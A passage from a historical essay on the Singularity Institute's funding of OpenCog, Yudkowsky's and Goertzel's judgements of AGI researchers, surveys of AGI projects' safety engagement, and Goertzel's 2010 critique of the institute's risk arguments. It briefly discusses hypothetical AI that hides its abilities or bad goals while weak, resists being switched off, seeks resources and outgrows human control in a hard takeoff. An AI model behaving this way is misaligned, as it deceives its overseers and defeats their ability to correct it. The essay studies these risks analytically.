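The institute also wanted to take up Shane Legg's 2006 argument about the limits of safety proofs. It considered his attempt a failure but thought this line of research had significant potential.

The practical proposals centred on AGISim, an open-source simulated world in which an AGI could play tag or copy structures made of blocks. Researchers would test its ethics by judging how sensitively it treated other agents in the simulation. The institute admitted that good results would not guarantee safety, but hoped such tests would become a standard part of AGI research. The main reason for caution was that an AI with bad goals may seem to work while it is weak, as Yudkowsky had told Bill Hibbard in 2003. Tests in AGISim would not reveal how the same system would behave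 after a thousand rewrites, but they could have caught cruder faults and given outsiders something to check.

Other plans were more remote. The institute wanted a programming language that was fast enough for AGI and let engineers prove that a program matched its design, and an operating system with the same property. It conceded that its own researchers could not complete projects of this size without partners. It also proposed adapting Lojban, a logic-based artificial language with a few hundred speakers, so that people could give an early AGI unambiguous instructions, including about ethics.

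All this was far more than an organisation with a handful of staff could do. The last of the eight areas, which covered reasoning with uncertain knowledge and a method for evolving small programs, was the closest to work already under way. Novamente's people had been developing both technologies for years, and both became central parts of OpenCog.

### How OpenCog started

In January 2008 the institute began paying Gustavo Gama, a full-time software engineer, and Joel Pitt, a part-time AI developer, to work on OpenCog. Goertzel's company, Novamente LLC, donated a large body of code and designs it had produced between 2001 and 2007. The project's wiki, *The Open Cognition Project*, listed both organisations as founding sponsors, with the institute contributing mainly money and Novamente mainly staff and other resources.

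The size of the institute's contribution is unclear. Reinhart did not list it, and he urged the institute to itemise its programme spending in more detail. He thought the 2008 deficit came from spending the 2007 surplus. New costs in 2008 included OpenCog's developers and a summer intern programme, but the forms do not separate them.

OpenCog consisted of a general framework and OpenCog Prime, the project's specific design for an AGI. The framework included AtomSpace, a fast shared memory for storing knowledge as a network, and CogServer, which ran and scheduled the programs that worked on it. These programs included Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN), which reasoned with uncertain knowledge, and MOSES, which evolved small programs. A separate component, RelEx, worked out how the words in an English sentence were related. A researcher who thought Goertzel's theory of mind was wrong could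 still use the framework to build a different system.

Eleven students joined for a few months that summer. The institute's history page lists them as interns, but Google paid them through its Summer of Code, which supports students working on open-source software. OpenCog shared them with OpenBiomind, a sister project for analysing biological data. The project reported on their work in *OpenCog and GSoC* (Google Open Source Blog, 2008).

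The student it considered most successful, Filip Maric, rebuilt the core of an English parser used by RelEx. His version expressed a sentence's grammar as a logic problem and used a general-purpose solver to find the best reading faster than the old parser did. Another student worked with Pitt to move much of PLN from proprietary code into OpenCog, which required solving many design problems. Two others improved OpenBiomind, one by giving biologists an interface that did not require typed commands.

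In October about 30 people came to a developers' meeting in Mountain View, California. The organisers attributed some of the attendance to interest generated by that month's Singularity Summit. Google supported a second group of students in 2009. Goertzel told applicants that the project had chosen nine, three of whom had already made significant contributions to the code.

### Safety in OpenCog's plans

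OpenCog's stated long-term goal was to speed up the development of beneficial AGI, which included creating "tools and protocols for AGI safety". The wiki's overview named the memory, the scheduler and the main reasoning programs, but no safety tool or protocol. None of the four student projects described in the 2008 report was about safety, though the report left out most of the other projects. All eight projects in Google's 2009 listing, *OpenCog sponsored by the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence*, were about abilities, data analysis or convenience for programmers.

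One of those eight would have taught OpenCog's virtual characters to understand simple language about their surroundings. The software could already control dogs and humanoids in virtual worlds, where they learned by imitation and reward. The ethics tests in the institute's research programme needed such a setting, and building a simple one might have made a good summer project.

The developers could reasonably have said that a virtual dog threatened no one and that they could not design safety tools for a mind that did not exist. Goertzel's forecasts weaken this defence. The New Atlantis (2009) reported that at the October 2009 Summit he recalled giving a 2006 talk called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity" and said he now had just seven years left. He meant that a positive Singularity could happen in that time if people really tried. If he believed this, he had reason to develop the safety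 tools soon.

In 2012 Goertzel and Pitt, whom the institute had once paid, published more detailed proposals in the form of nine ways to bias an open-source AGI towards Friendliness. They recommended a stable hierarchy of goals, which Novamente had lacked in 2002. They also wanted early self-improvement to be fairly slow, with people closely involved, and the theory of AGI ethics to advance together with the software. These are sensible precautions, but an open-source project cannot impose them on everyone. Outsiders can inspect OpenCog's code, which makes it easier to check than a secret project, but anyone can also copy the code and remove whatever slows its self-improvement.

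The institute could have made its funding conditional on safety measures, but OpenCog's overview mentions no such condition. The institute also had no obvious standard to apply, since by 2006 Yudkowsky had disowned nearly all the positive proposals behind its 2001 Guidelines. It briefly resembled the parent organisation that Legg proposed in 2009, though with only one team, and it gave up that role before OpenCog had succeeded or failed.

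### The end of the arrangement

Emerson left in early 2009, and Michael Vassar announced himself as the institute's president on 16 February. Goertzel recalled that the institute's relationship with OpenCog shrank substantially after this change, but it did not end at once. The 2009 Summer of Code listing still named the institute as OpenCog's sponsor and described OpenCog as the umbrella for all its applied research. Goertzel signed messages as the institute's director of research that spring or summer, and the institute gave him the same title in its listing for his talk at the October Summit.

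In the IEET essay, Goertzel wrote that the institute had decided OpenCog was "no longer within its focus". After a delay, he gave up the title because he had no research left to direct there, but he remained an adviser. Timelines dates his departure from the post to 2010. Goertzel also wrote that the institute had been "quite good to me, overall".

He also said that he had never directed any of its research apart from OpenCog. Other people ran the rest, and occasional discussions about working in a more unified way came to nothing. Timelines, apparently relying on the institute's own history page, likewise says that Goertzel's work there was limited to OpenCog and related projects. Only Goertzel gives the explanation that OpenCog no longer fitted the institute's focus.

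Readers of the institute's website would probably have assumed that its director of research was in charge of the eight research areas. Goertzel reasonably regarded the actual arrangement as normal for a small start-up, but its drawback was that the people thinking about Friendliness and the people building an AGI did not work together, although both worked under the institute's name. There is no sign that the first group ever reviewed the second group's design. Yudkowsky had argued since 2001 that safety must be part of an AI's design from an early stage, and for about two years his institute had a project on which it could try this.

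### Other money for Goertzel's work

OpenCog continued without the institute, and Goertzel looked for money wherever he could find it. One of his backers was the financier Jeffrey Epstein, who went to jail in Florida in 2008 for sex offences. After the US Justice Department released its files on Epstein, Goertzel listed the sums in *Goertzel vs Epstein*. He reconstructed the figures mostly from the released emails and warned that some details might be slightly wrong.

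Epstein's largest contribution was about $100,000 in 2001 for a one-year research fellowship at the University of New Mexico. In 2009 he gave $2,000 to the Singularity Institute for a videographer, $10,000 to sponsor a conference and, as far as Goertzel could recall, $50,000 for six months' work on a book about AGI design. Later payments included matching funds for Hong Kong government grants to OpenCog.

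Goertzel put the total at about $360,000, and wrote that roughly $100,000 came after Epstein's 2008 sentence and the rest before. His own list shows the reverse, with payments from 2009 onwards adding up to about $260,000 and the fellowship as the only earlier payment. He said he had accepted Epstein's false account of the case without checking it, and deeply regretted dealing with him.

The South China Morning Post examined nearly 800 pages of the files. Mycroft's *Epstein funded AI pioneer, helped him get HK$8.9 million* reported that Epstein provided at least US$113,000 for OpenCog between 2010 and 2015. The newspaper found no evidence connecting Goertzel with Epstein's crimes.

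### LessWrong, visiting fellows and the 2010 mission

While OpenCog was losing the institute's support, Yudkowsky's writing was becoming the institute's main source of recruits. In February 2009 he started LessWrong, a community website about rationality, with his Overcoming Bias essays as its first material. The institute hoped the site would teach people to think carefully about philanthropy and about the problems they had to solve before building a provably safe AI. It also called the site a key place for recruiting.

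Many of those recruits came as visiting fellows, under a programme that began in June 2009. Fellows stayed between a week and three months, and the institute paid for their flights, food and lodging. Staff told GiveWell (2011) that by February 2011 the programme cost about $15,000 a month, or $180,000 a year. Yudkowsky was then earning about $80,000 a year and Vassar $60,000.

In 2003 the institute was looking mainly for programmers, but by 2010 it wanted people with a wider range of skills. *Be a Visiting Fellow at the Singularity Institute* (2010), a call for applicants, treated programming as one useful skill among many and asked for people who could start projects without supervision, build a community or win mathematics competitions. The call described the institute's work as "the task of averting human extinction" and admitted that it had major gaps.

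In 2009 the institute's researchers and fellows produced papers on arms control, machine ethics and the mathematics of ideal agents like Marcus Hutter's AIXI. That December, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's widely used textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, mentioned Friendly AI and cited Yudkowsky for the first time. In November 2009 an intern, Amy Willey Labenz, discovered a theft from the institute, which it later reported as $118,803.

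The institute changed the mission on its tax forms again in 2010. It now aimed to develop "the theory and particulars of safe self-improving Artificial Intelligence", rather than the AGI itself, as in the previous version. It also aimed to foster a research community focused on "safe" AGI, while the 2007 wording had covered AGI in general. It added a third aim of improving humanity's chances of surviving future technology of any kind.

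The word "particulars" allowed for building something eventually, but OpenCog would have fitted this mission much less well than the old one. The change had already happened in practice. Goertzel observed in October 2010 that the institute's research group was not attempting any practical AGI work. He attributed this to its belief that an AGI without a proof of safety would very probably end the human race, and he had decided to explain publicly why he did not share that belief.

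## How AGI researchers were judged, and what surveys of them found

The Singularity Institute feared an AGI without a proof of safety, so it had good reason to find out who else was building one and how careful they were. For years it relied mostly on Yudkowsky's opinion of the researchers he met. From 2009 other people sent out questionnaires, and later tried to list every AGI project and check what each had published about safety.

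### Yudkowsky on Minsky and Goertzel

In October 2000 Brian Atkins told a public mailing list that Marvin Minsky was definitely thinking about the dangers of AI, since Minsky had attended Yudkowsky's talk on the subject at a Foresight Institute gathering. Yudkowsky disagreed, writing in the message where he passed on Minsky's Goldbach example that Minsky had apparently learned nothing from the talk and seemed unwilling to discuss the problem. Yudkowsky had therefore "written him off", at least until something changed.

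Yudkowsky was more hopeful about Goertzel, although they disagreed about the speed of takeoff. Goertzel had read Yudkowsky's design document, and Yudkowsky still hoped to persuade him. He evidently cared more about whether researchers would work through the argument than about whether they were famous or even agreed with him. This was sensible, because someone who refuses to discuss a danger probably won't guard against it.

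But he wanted people to work through his own argument, so he could easily have mistaken a lack of interest in his theory for a lack of interest in the problem. He also dismissed Minsky on very little evidence. Six months later, *Creating Friendly AI* used almost the same example as Minsky's, with the Riemann Hypothesis in place of the Goldbach Conjecture.

### The creationist at lunch

Yudkowsky gave his opinion of the whole field in *Above-Average AI Scientists* (Yudkowsky, 2008). He described having lunch at one of the first AGI conferences with a man who ran a funded AGI project at a major corporation. When Yudkowsky mentioned evolutionary psychology, he learned that the man was a creationist. The man had better credentials than Yudkowsky, more experience, plenty of computing power and probably at least three times his pay. Like nearly everyone in the field, he was writing code without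 waiting for a theory precise enough to keep a self-improving system stable.

Yudkowsky said this was when he really understood that "there was no test you needed to pass" before starting an AGI project. Until then he had thought that other AGI researchers were falling short of an ideal, that anyone attempting to build AGI should feel the enormous weight of the consequences. He now thought most of them had no such ideal. In his view, they liked the idea of building a thinking machine, had a design in mind and did not see why the problem was hard.

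Yudkowsky rated the average person at an AGI conference above the average at an ordinary AI conference, but well below eminent researchers such as John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, or Peter Norvig of Google. He put this down to self-selection. In the early days, someone as able as McCarthy would try to build a general intelligence because nobody knew how difficult it was. By 2008, someone as able as Norvig knew what he could and couldn't do, and made his name in mainstream AI instead. In Yudkowsky's view, this left AGI with people who "fail to comprehend the difficulty of AGI". He had assumed nearly the reverse in 2001, when his case against regulation relied on the most advanced projects having the brightest researchers.

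He did not think these people were malicious, or even dangerous as individuals. "Only the mob of them is dangerous," he wrote, because a community can keep each member's partial successes and build on them. Evolution had produced human intelligence similarly, by accumulating lucky changes with no understanding involved. In a comment, he guessed that one engineer could achieve in a year what would take evolution about a million years. A crowd of ordinary engineers might therefore stumble on an AI too, with about as much control over the result as evolution had over human beings.

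If that is right, no single project is much reason to panic, and Yudkowsky said he didn't panic when yet another group promised general intelligence in five years. One commenter knew of only one company making that promise, Voss's, and asked which the others were. But the theory also implies that shared code and conferences are the riskiest part of the field, because partial successes spread through them. When Yudkowsky wrote this, his own institute was paying for an open-source AGI project, and its director of research, Goertzel, was helping to run the AGI conferences.

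Another commenter thought society would be safer with more people involved, and asked why a crowd should be more dangerous than a single lab. Yudkowsky did not reply. A crowd can share safety methods as well as shortcuts, and its members may notice mistakes that a secretive lab would miss. His theory is most worrying if, as he believed, safety methods are much harder to invent and copy than abilities are.

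### Objections to Yudkowsky's method

Yudkowsky based these judgements on conversations, websites and a few memorable people, and did not say how many AGI researchers he had spoken to. One of the people he remembered, a creationist he met at lunch, stood out partly because he was unusual. Yudkowsky admitted that the man was an extreme example, but thought that many more AGI enthusiasts took spiritual or psychic ideas seriously.

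A commenter signing as "Ben G", apparently Goertzel, doubted that Yudkowsky could judge people who thought very differently from him. He argued that human intelligence has many sides and cannot be neatly ranked in levels. Nobody knew which abilities AGI would require, so a researcher whom Yudkowsky considered mediocre might excel at something more important that Yudkowsky could not recognise. Yudkowsky asked his critics whether a creationist could really know enough to build a mind reliably, rather than by luck as one of a mob. "Ben G" replied emphatically that one could. Another commenter listed religious people who had made major contributions to the theory of rationality, such as the game theorist Robert Aumann.

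The anecdote is probably better evidence about caution than about ability. People can be brilliant in one area and still refuse to apply what they know there to their other beliefs. A researcher who does this with evolution might also do it with the danger of his own project. But an atheist might do the same, and Yudkowsky's history before 2002 is a good example.

The economist Robin Hanson had raised a different problem the day before. Famous people struck Yudkowsky as unusually intelligent, and he took this as a sign that he could recognise ability. Hanson pointed out that Yudkowsky might just be impressed by the same things that had impressed everyone else, such as confidence and fluency. Yudkowsky accepted that the argument had force, but replied that nobody could fake a good conversation about mathematics. He would not give up his judgement unless someone offered a better standard.

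The essay described how the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, at age 12, had tried to write a program that could pass for human and obey Asimov's laws. Aaronson replied that he had never really expected to succeed but had learned something by trying, and that AGI researchers who failed at their main goal might still succeed at something. Yudkowsky answered that people can also learn something by taking apart an alarm clock. Under Yudkowsky's own theory of the mob, however, partial successes made the community dangerous, so Aaronson's point was alarming.

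A commenter called Phil thought Yudkowsky was measuring the wrong thing. Yudkowsky might be likelier than others to build a good AI, but Phil thought that if he were wrong he would also be likelier to forge ahead and ignore people who pointed out his errors. Phil proposed a score for anyone seeking to build an AGI:

intelligence × precision / self-estimated precision

Precision here means the fraction of a person's answers that are good. If two equally intelligent people are both right 80 per cent of the time, but one knows this and the other believes he is always right, the second person's score is a fifth lower. An equally intelligent person who was also right 80 per cent of the time but estimated 40 per cent would score twice as much as the person with the accurate estimate. Phil admitted that rewarding underconfidence was a flaw, but preferred it to the alternative because he considered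 overconfidence "a serious character flaw in a potential god". The formula is crude, but it measures something close to safety, whereas Yudkowsky was ranking people mainly by ability.

Yudkowsky was also a rival of the people he was judging, because the institute competed with them for donors and recruits. Since 2002 he had been explaining to AGI researchers why he had no code, and that looked much wiser if those who did have code were out of their depth. One of the few exceptions he named, Steve Omohundro, was an adviser to the institute. But Yudkowsky also criticised himself in the essay. He wrote that comparing himself with other AGI builders when he was young had left him far too impressed with himself, and that he should have compared himself with people like Norvig.

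### The level of concern in 2013

Five years later, Yudkowsky still thought AI projects weren't concerned enough about safety. MIRI (2014) is the transcript of a conversation about MIRI's strategy between Yudkowsky, Luke Muehlhauser, Holden Karnofsky and two researchers, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei. Amodei later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. Yudkowsky said he had never had much hope of approaching some random AGI project just before it destroyed the world and giving it results that would make its AI safe. The project would need to have worked with a reasonable level of concern from the beginning, a level he described as "way, way beyond the level of concern we currently observe in AI projects".

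He named no project and gave no scale, so nobody could use the remark to compare groups. It also depended on the technical belief that a builder can't add safety to a finished system. Steinhardt wasn't convinced, and thought there was a trade-off in which more technical research on safety would let builders introduce it later. If he was right, a project with only moderate concern might still turn out safely, provided somebody else had done the research. Judging the same behaviour, someone who agreed with Yudkowsky would fail nearly every project, while someone who agreed with Steinhardt might pass some.

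### The AGI-09 survey

*How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) reported a survey of 21 people at the second AGI conference, in Washington in March 2009. Ben Goertzel carried it out with his father Ted, a sociologist, and Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks. According to Baum's *Artificial General Intelligence Research Page*, they adapted it from earlier expert elicitations, studies in which specialists give probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers.

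Eleven of the 21 participants were academics, including six doctoral students. The other ten were six lead researchers at independent AI groups or information technology organisations, two researchers at large corporations, an administrator at a nonprofit and a patent attorney. All but four of the 21 were doing AI research. The questionnaire asked when AI would reach four milestones: doing as well as a third-grade child (aged about eight or nine), passing the Turing test by conversing well enough to seem human, producing science worthy of a Nobel prize, and surpassing people altogether. For each, participants gave a best estimate and the dates by which they were 10, 25, 75 and 90 per cent confident that AI would have reached it.

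AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* (2014), a summary by a research group that collects AI forecasts, gives median dates for passing the Turing test of 2020 for a 10 per cent chance, 2040 for 50 per cent and 2075 for 90 per cent. Participants decided for themselves what counted as passing, but those who asked were told to imagine an hour's conversation, because a simple chatbot might get through five minutes. Language models could pass for human in short text conversations by the mid-2020s, so the median date of 2040 may turn out to have been too late.

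Participants agreed that superhuman AI would not come before the other milestones, but disagreed about the order of the rest. One thought winning a Nobel prize would be easier for a machine than passing the Turing test, because the test would require it to hide its superior abilities.

They also doubted that money would help much. When asked to imagine funding of $100 billion a year (or, because of a typing error in some copies, $1 billion), they changed their predicted dates by only a few years. Some feared that scholars would spend their time on money and administration. Goertzel and colleagues argued that these doubts were very likely sincere, because the people who held them would have gained most from the money. That is a good point, though several participants recommended spreading modest sums among many different groups, which would also have suited people with small projects of their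 own.

#### Who builds the first AGI?

The survey also asked how likely a bad outcome for humanity would be if the first AGI to pass the Turing test came from an open-source project, the US military or a profit-seeking company. Four participants put the probability above 60 per cent in all three cases. Only four people gave the same estimate for every developer, and the rest disagreed about which was most dangerous. Some participants worried mainly about the AGI itself, while others worried more about what its owners would do with it.

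Four people out of 21 is a striking share at a conference for people who wanted AGI to succeed, but the numbers are very small. Even if the 21 had been a random sample of the field, the result would be consistent with anywhere from about 5 to 42 per cent of AGI researchers holding that view. The four were not necessarily building AGIs, since some participants did no AI research. A person can also expect a bad outcome without doing anything about it, as Hugo de Garis did for years.

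#### Selection bias

AI Impacts thought the participants were probably more optimistic about dates than other experts, because people who think AGI is centuries away rarely attend a conference about building it. A 2006 poll at another AI conference supports this. Asked when computers would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, 41 per cent of respondents said in more than 50 years and another 41 per cent said never.

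Later surveys suggest a smaller bias. AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll* compares several groups that answered the same questions a few years later. The median date for a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI was 2040 among people from AGI conferences and 2048 among people from a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI. But 65 per cent of the AGI group replied and only 43 per cent of the philosophy group did, and those who thought the question was silly may have ignored it. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) found a median of 2050 in another small group. According to the announcement of its results, people who answer such surveys seem to think about the subject in similar ways.

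By 2023 the surveys had become much larger. One listed by AI Impacts had 1,714 respondents, who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Their median date was 2047. The surveys' definitions differ, so the dates are only roughly comparable, but the AGI group's forecasts no longer looked eccentric.

None of this corrects for bias in the answers about danger. AGI builders have a reason to play down the risk, because it reflects on their work, but people who think AI will soon be powerful also have more reason to fear it. Nobody knows which bias was stronger among the 21 respondents.

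### Alexander Kruel's interviews

In 2011 Alexander Kruel began emailing researchers questions about AI risk and publishing their replies. *Interview series on risks from AI* lists his interviewees, who included AGI builders such as Pei Wang and Richard Loosemore and established academics such as Nils Nilsson and Alan Bundy. Shane Legg also replied, and ranked AI as his greatest worry for the century.

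According to AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* (2014), Kruel interviewed 37 experts, and most seem to have found it implausible that human-level AI would lead to human extinction. Among those who gave a full set of dates, the medians were 2025 for a 10 per cent chance of human-level AI, 2035 for 50 per cent and 2070 for 90 per cent. These dates are probably too early for the whole group, because experts who considered human-level AI a fantasy were less likely to give all three dates.

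The replies do not contradict the AGI-09 survey, because an outcome can be very bad for humanity without killing everybody, and Kruel asked about extinction. As quoted in *Interview Series On Risks From AI*, he asked for the probability that people would become extinct within 100 years because of an AI that could modify itself and was "not provably non-dangerous". That wording was close to the institute's own theory. A researcher who had never heard that an AI might need a proof of safety had to understand the idea, and perhaps get over some irritation with it, before giving an estimate.

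An editor of the wiki page for *Interview series on risks from AI* complained that Kruel had taken no care to avoid questions that would make experts treat the subject with "maximum disdain". Kruel replied, in a discussion preserved with the series, that he had twice asked the LessWrong community to help refine the questions. That may not have helped, since its members were used to the institute's vocabulary and might not have noticed how strange it sounded to others.

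The interviews were still useful because people gave reasons as well as numbers. Readers could see whether a researcher had considered the argument that a capable AI would resist being switched off, or had only dismissed killer robots from films. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, an online study guide, notes that Nick Bostrom quoted Nilsson's reply in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Muehlhauser interview series on AGI* lists a similar set, including Muehlhauser's 2012 discussions with Goertzel and Hibbard. These discussions allowed follow-up arguments, so they showed the reasons for a disagreement more clearly, but their answers were harder to count.

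### Baum's surveys of AGI projects

In *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, Baum (2017) studied projects instead of people, because a researcher may worry about AI while working for a project that does nothing about the risks. He tried to identify every active AGI project from published papers, websites and news articles. He found 45 in 30 countries, and most were not active on safety, according to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, which published the survey.

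*2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) repeated the 2017 survey with a wider search and found 72 active projects in 37 countries. It also found 25 projects, many of them small companies, that had been active in 2017 but were missing from the first survey.

They put each project into one of four categories:

- **Active** projects had dedicated efforts to address AGI safety.
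- **Moderate** projects acknowledged safety issues but had no dedicated effort.
- **Dismissive** projects argued that concerns about safety were mistaken.
- **Unspecified** projects had published too little for the researchers to decide.

| Projects | Active | Moderate | Dismissive | Unspecified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017, original list | 13 | 4 | 2 | 26 | 45 |
| 2017, with projects found later | 16 | 11 | 4 | 39 | 70 |
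| 2020 | 18 | 12 | 4 | 38 | 72 |

The share of projects with active or moderate engagement with safety rose only slightly, from 39 per cent on the fuller 2017 list to 42 per cent in 2020, and more than half still had no identifiable position. Fitzgerald and colleagues considered this strong evidence of widespread neglect, though they noted that some projects might work on safety without publishing anything about it. The figures could also overstate engagement, since a company can publish a page about safety and do nothing more.

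The rules for mixed cases made the field look slightly more concerned than it was. Projects that acknowledged some safety issues but dismissed others counted as moderate. Loosemore's company Susaro, for instance, admitted that AGI carried risks but considered them implausible if people built it correctly. It still counted among the 30 projects that were engaged on safety, meaning active or moderate.

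#### Projects from the 2000s

Some projects from the 2000s were still active in 2020, and two of them, Wang's NARS and Goertzel's OpenCog, were among the 30 engaged on safety. So was NNAISENSE, a newer company led by Jürgen Schmidhuber. NARS and NNAISENSE were unusual for projects with purely intellectual goals. Only 4 of those 11 projects were engaged on safety, compared with 11 of the 20 with purely humanitarian goals.

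OpenCog's place among the 30 is unsurprising, since Goertzel had been writing about AGI ethics for almost twenty years. But the survey's categories do not indicate whether those ideas had affected the software. In 2008 and 2009, OpenCog promised safety tools while its student programmers worked on other things. Someone applying the same rules then could have counted it as moderate based on that promise alone.

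The survey singled out academic projects for neglecting safety, but its own figures suggest the contrast with companies is weak. Of the 42 projects based purely in companies, 19 (45 per cent) were engaged with safety, compared with 5 of the 13 purely academic ones (38 per cent). If one more of those 13 had been engaged, the gap would have closed.

By 2020 the largest AGI projects included DeepMind and OpenAI, which had each hired many leading AI researchers and were collaborating on safety research. Yudkowsky had allowed for something like this in 2008. He warned that nobody could use the people then in the field to predict how well future researchers would understand Friendly AI, because a breakthrough might "repopulate" the field with people as able as Norvig. This caveat proved more useful than his ranking of the people at AGI conferences. He had also underestimated what one of them could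 do, since Legg helped found DeepMind two years later.

Counting projects hides this change, because a hobbyist's project counts as much as DeepMind. The largest projects had over 100 times as many full-time staff as the smallest. The safety work of the four largest projects probably matters more for estimating the danger than that of the other 68.

The researchers also found 39 projects that claimed to focus on AGI but showed little sign of working on it. They suspected that some were using the term to attract attention. According to Goertzel, researchers in the early 2000s had hidden their AGI projects to protect their reputations.

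### A safety rating agency

*Create a Direct Friendly AGI Investment Vehicle*, the online discussion from DeepMind's early years, includes a suggestion that would have made this sort of assessment a regular service. A participant with savings to invest proposed a fund for safer AGI designs and wanted the institute to act as a "safety rating agency", drawing on safety guidelines that another participant, John Maxwell, had suggested. Someone at the institute, apparently Muehlhauser, replied with an invitation to discuss it by email, but nothing seems to have come of it.

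None of these methods would have given a rating agency enough information. On a questionnaire, de Garis would have given a high probability of disaster, which might have looked like concern. Under Baum's categories, he would probably have counted as moderate, since he acknowledged the danger but had no dedicated safety project. A conversation would have been more informative, because he openly said that building godlike machines was worth the risk. But a less candid builder could hide the same opinion, and then an investor would need to see the project's designs, budget and record of turning down risky work.

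Even with that access, the agency would have needed a standard, and Yudkowsky no longer stood by most of the ideas behind the 2001 Guidelines.

The institute wasn't independent, either. Peter Thiel, one of its most important donors, could have lost money if it gave DeepMind or Vicarious a bad rating, and other investors would have found a good rating hard to trust.

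## Goertzel's 2010 case against the Singularity Institute's view of AGI risk

In October 2010, some of the Singularity Institute's supporters criticised Goertzel's own project, OpenCog, in the comments on a blog post he had written about it. Many said that building an AGI without a proof of Friendliness was much the same as killing everybody. Some hoped that he would fail, and one compared going ahead to committing the Holocaust. Goertzel replied on 29 October in the essay *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (Goertzel, 2010), where he also explained how his job at the institute had ended.

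### The "Scary Idea"

Goertzel rejected what he called the Scary Idea, the view that anyone who moves towards advanced AGI without a "provably non-dangerous" design is highly likely to end the human race. He accepted that an AGI could wipe out humanity in the worst case, and thought nanotechnology, biotechnology and narrow AI could too, but he objected to "highly likely". The probability matters because people who think an AGI will almost certainly kill everyone should not build one, or even publish theories about how to do it, while people who think it only might can still try to build one carefully.

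He said he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject without finding a clear argument for the Scary Idea. He therefore put one together from things he had heard and read, using four premises:

1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would be very unlikely to be friendly to people.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values may rapidly diverge into something with little respect for them.
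3. A hard takeoff is fairly likely once an AGI reaches a certain level of intelligence, and people would have little hope of stopping it.
4. Unless it starts from a provably Friendly design, a hard takeoff is highly likely to produce an AGI that does not respect people's right to exist.

Goertzel agreed that the conclusion made sense for anyone who accepted these premises.

The institute published its own short summary that year, *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, 2010). It began with Omohundro's point that an AI pursuing almost any goal would seek resources, including those that people need to live.

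This is close to Goertzel's reconstruction, but the conclusion is weaker. The paper states that a broad range of designs "could cause human extinction", and that predicting whether things would go well or badly was not its task. Either Goertzel had exaggerated the institute's view, or its staff claimed more in conversation than they did in print. He later gave an example that supports the second explanation. Anna Salamon, one of the paper's authors, guest-lectured in 2010 on a course he and his father taught at Rutgers University. As he remembered it, she told the students that a superhuman AGI built without an explicit theory of Friendliness was almost sure to destroy humanity. When he asked why, she gave the argument about random minds. When he disputed that, she said there was at least some risk and it was better to be safe than sorry.

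### Random minds and fragile values

Goertzel found the claim about random minds reasonably plausible. He wondered whether enough intelligence might bring a sense of connection with other beings, but he was not at all certain, and one reader pointed out that human psychopaths function without empathy. He had given Salamon a better answer, which was that nobody proposed to pick a mind at random. He wanted to build one with a roughly humanlike design and Friendly-looking goals, raise it with care and make it part of society.

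This is a good reply, and it means the premise supports very little by itself. But people who aim at a target instead of choosing at random can still miss, as a poor darts player rarely hits the bullseye. Whether builders would hit their target depends on how small it is, which was the subject of the premise about fragile values.

Goertzel doubted that human values were particularly fragile, since they had changed over the centuries, already took many forms and would probably go on changing along with technology. Yudkowsky's claim was about what could happen if programmers left a value out of an AI, rather than about values changing over time. In a January 2009 essay, he imagined an AI with nearly every human value except a dislike of boredom. Such an AI might work out the single best experience and repeat it forever. Yudkowsky and colleagues regarded past changes in morality as progress,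 and warned that an AI with the explicit values of 1800 might now be fighting to bring back slavery.

Goertzel had caused some of the confusion himself by wording the premise as a worry about values diverging. He later described human values as "nebulous and fuzzy and ever-shifting", and said that people know them more through habit and empathy than in words, which is one reason Yudkowsky thought them so hard to specify. Goertzel concluded that an AGI should learn them by living with people. Yudkowsky and colleagues also suggested that an AI might learn human values by observing people and asking them questions. Both sides therefore agreed that somebody would probably have to teach an AI human values, but they disagreed about whether teaching would also make it care about them.

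The boredom example shows that one omission could be disastrous, but only if the AI is powerful enough to remake the world and determined to achieve its goals as fully as possible. People with somewhat different values live together fairly well, partly because none of them can impose their values on everyone else.

### How fast an AGI would improve

Goertzel thought a hard takeoff was possible but would not estimate its probability. He thought one was very unlikely before an AGI had obviously shown the general intelligence of a very bright person, and he expected progress up to that point to be fairly gradual.

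Yudkowsky and colleagues admitted that the speed of a takeoff was hard to estimate but expected it to be high. Most AI researchers thought the missing ingredient was software, and by the time someone wrote it, there might be more than enough computers to run many fast copies. They also suspected that humans were about the least intelligent species capable of building a technological civilisation, so much greater intelligence would be possible.

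Yudkowsky had debated the question with Robin Hanson on Overcoming Bias in late 2008. Hanson started from economic history. He estimated that the human economy had doubled about every 250,000 years when people foraged, every 1,000 years when they farmed and every 15 years since industry took over. Each change had made growth 60 to 250 times faster. Another change of that size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months.

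Hanson therefore expected extremely fast growth, but he thought it would be spread across the economy. He argued that progress comes from many small innovations, which groups that fall behind can buy or copy, so a single laboratory was unlikely to outgrow everyone else combined. Yudkowsky thought one might, because an AI could use each gain in intelligence to look for the next one, whereas farming and industry had made people richer without redesigning their brains. He pointed out that fairly modest changes to an ape's brain had produced a species that dominated the planet, and that chimpanzees had not shared in the benefits by trading with it.

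Neither man persuaded the other. Hanson had only two earlier jumps to generalise from, and Yudkowsky had one, plus an untested theory of intelligence. But the debate separated the question of how fast AI will improve from the question of whether one project will get far ahead of the rest, which the term "hard takeoff" tends to conflate.

Goertzel's essay was mainly about when a takeoff might begin, and he was closer to Yudkowsky on what would happen next. He later told the debate host Liron Shapira, in *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, that he had long expected a human-level AGI to rewrite its own code and build itself better hardware, which would speed up progress. Gradual progress towards the human level would give people some warning of this, but they would have to act on it before AI reached that level.

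### Provable safety and GOLEM

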